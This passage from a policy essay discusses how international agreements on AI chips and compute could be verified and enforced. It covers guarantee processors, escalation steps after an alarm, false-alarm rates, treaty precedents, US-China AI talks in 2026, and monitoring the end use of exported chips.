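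Inspectors can come from an international body, as in the IAEA, or from the rival state, as in the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Either way, someone must build equipment that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. They also think military data centres could use the technology without an outside connection, releasing only brief statements of compliance. Armies would have to accept foreign-designed hardware in their most secret facilities, a much larger request than asking a company for billing records.

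Ansari finds that the methods ready for use today mostly offer monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those that a treaty between states needs most, such as metering inside the chip and proof of training, are still being researched. More powerful methods also face stronger political objections. For example, a remote off-switch for chips would give the few states that make the chips leverage over all the others.

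### After an alarm

A provider that suspects a forbidden use can ask the customer for an explanation, restrict or suspend the service, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry, and report the matter to the authorities. Between states, an unjustified accusation can damage the agreement, so Baker and colleagues propose steps that rise in cost:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
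2. It investigates the suspect site more closely, with more samples, more interviews or a full recount. The IAEA sometimes has a plant measure its whole stock again, which is slow and expensive.
3. It asks for more intrusive access. An automatic test that normally gives only a yes or no could reveal more, or people could read the operator's code.
4. In an emergency, it demands that some or all of the clusters shut down during the investigation.
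5. The other parties impose partial penalties, so that a state can't gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

If a violation is clear, the other parties can impose sanctions or export controls, withhold shared benefits, or stop complying themselves. Baker and colleagues also list cyber or military attacks, though they hope that such threats would deter violations and never need to be carried out.

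The cheap early steps matter because false alarms are certain. With 500 declared clusters and a 1% chance of a false alarm at each one every month, inspectors would open about 60 inquiries a year even if everyone complied. They could settle many of these under a cap on training by rerunning part of the work, but under a ban on military use, rerunning it would only reproduce the same numbers without revealing their purpose.

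An agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as Baker and colleagues recommend. This establishes fault but doesn't guarantee a remedy. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA's request to inspect two sites after inspectors found discrepancies in the country's plutonium figures. The agency referred the case to the UN Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined and promised to give up its weapons.

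### Official talks in 2026

Governments have not publicly begun to negotiate anything this detailed. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits. The quoted passages contain no provisions for inspections or declarations.

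Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help with verification later, because states that examine each other's models must agree on what a test measures. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

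Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview he described a narrower commitment, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The two versions would require different checks, because choosing one target is a military decision but hardly a major operation. A person who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is "involved" under either version. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but gave no method of verification.

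Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that agreement also had no inspections. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that AI arms control may be premature and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other more about their military AI research. These fit the present talks better than a treaty would, since they involve openness but set no limits to enforce.

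### The case for and against monitoring end use

Baker and colleagues give a good commercial and political reason to try to verify how AI chips are used. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with the military ones that prompted the controls. If it could verify how buyers used the chips, companies could sell more of them and the restrictions could still serve their purpose. The Chinese hospital group that needs a licence for its diagnostic model would benefit directly. Even incomplete monitoring can help, because investigators can check a tip against the records and a customer with something to hide has to keep its lies consistent.

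G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing an assurance scheme meant to make the use of computing more transparent, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Such a scheme is most promising for a large, fixed site with a few known tenants, where staff can visit the customers and learn what they do.

The objections are strongest for ordinary public clouds, where false alarms would probably outnumber correct ones and an army could respond to closer inspection by moving to its own machines. Monitoring also needs the consent of the suspected party, which can withdraw it in a crisis, when the information matters most.

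The risk of relying on monitoring therefore depends largely on whether it adds to another control or replaces it. A provider that checks its customers' declared purposes on top of its identity checks loses little if the extra check fails. A government that allows chip sales it would otherwise block, because it trusts reports of civilian use, takes a larger risk. The January 2026 rule on sales to China takes some of this risk, since it accepts the buyer's assurances about military use and remote users. The rule has had little testing because China has ordered few of the chips, according to Bessent's report on H200 orders in November. If a buyer broke its promise, BIS could refuse the next licence, but the chips already delivered would stay in China.
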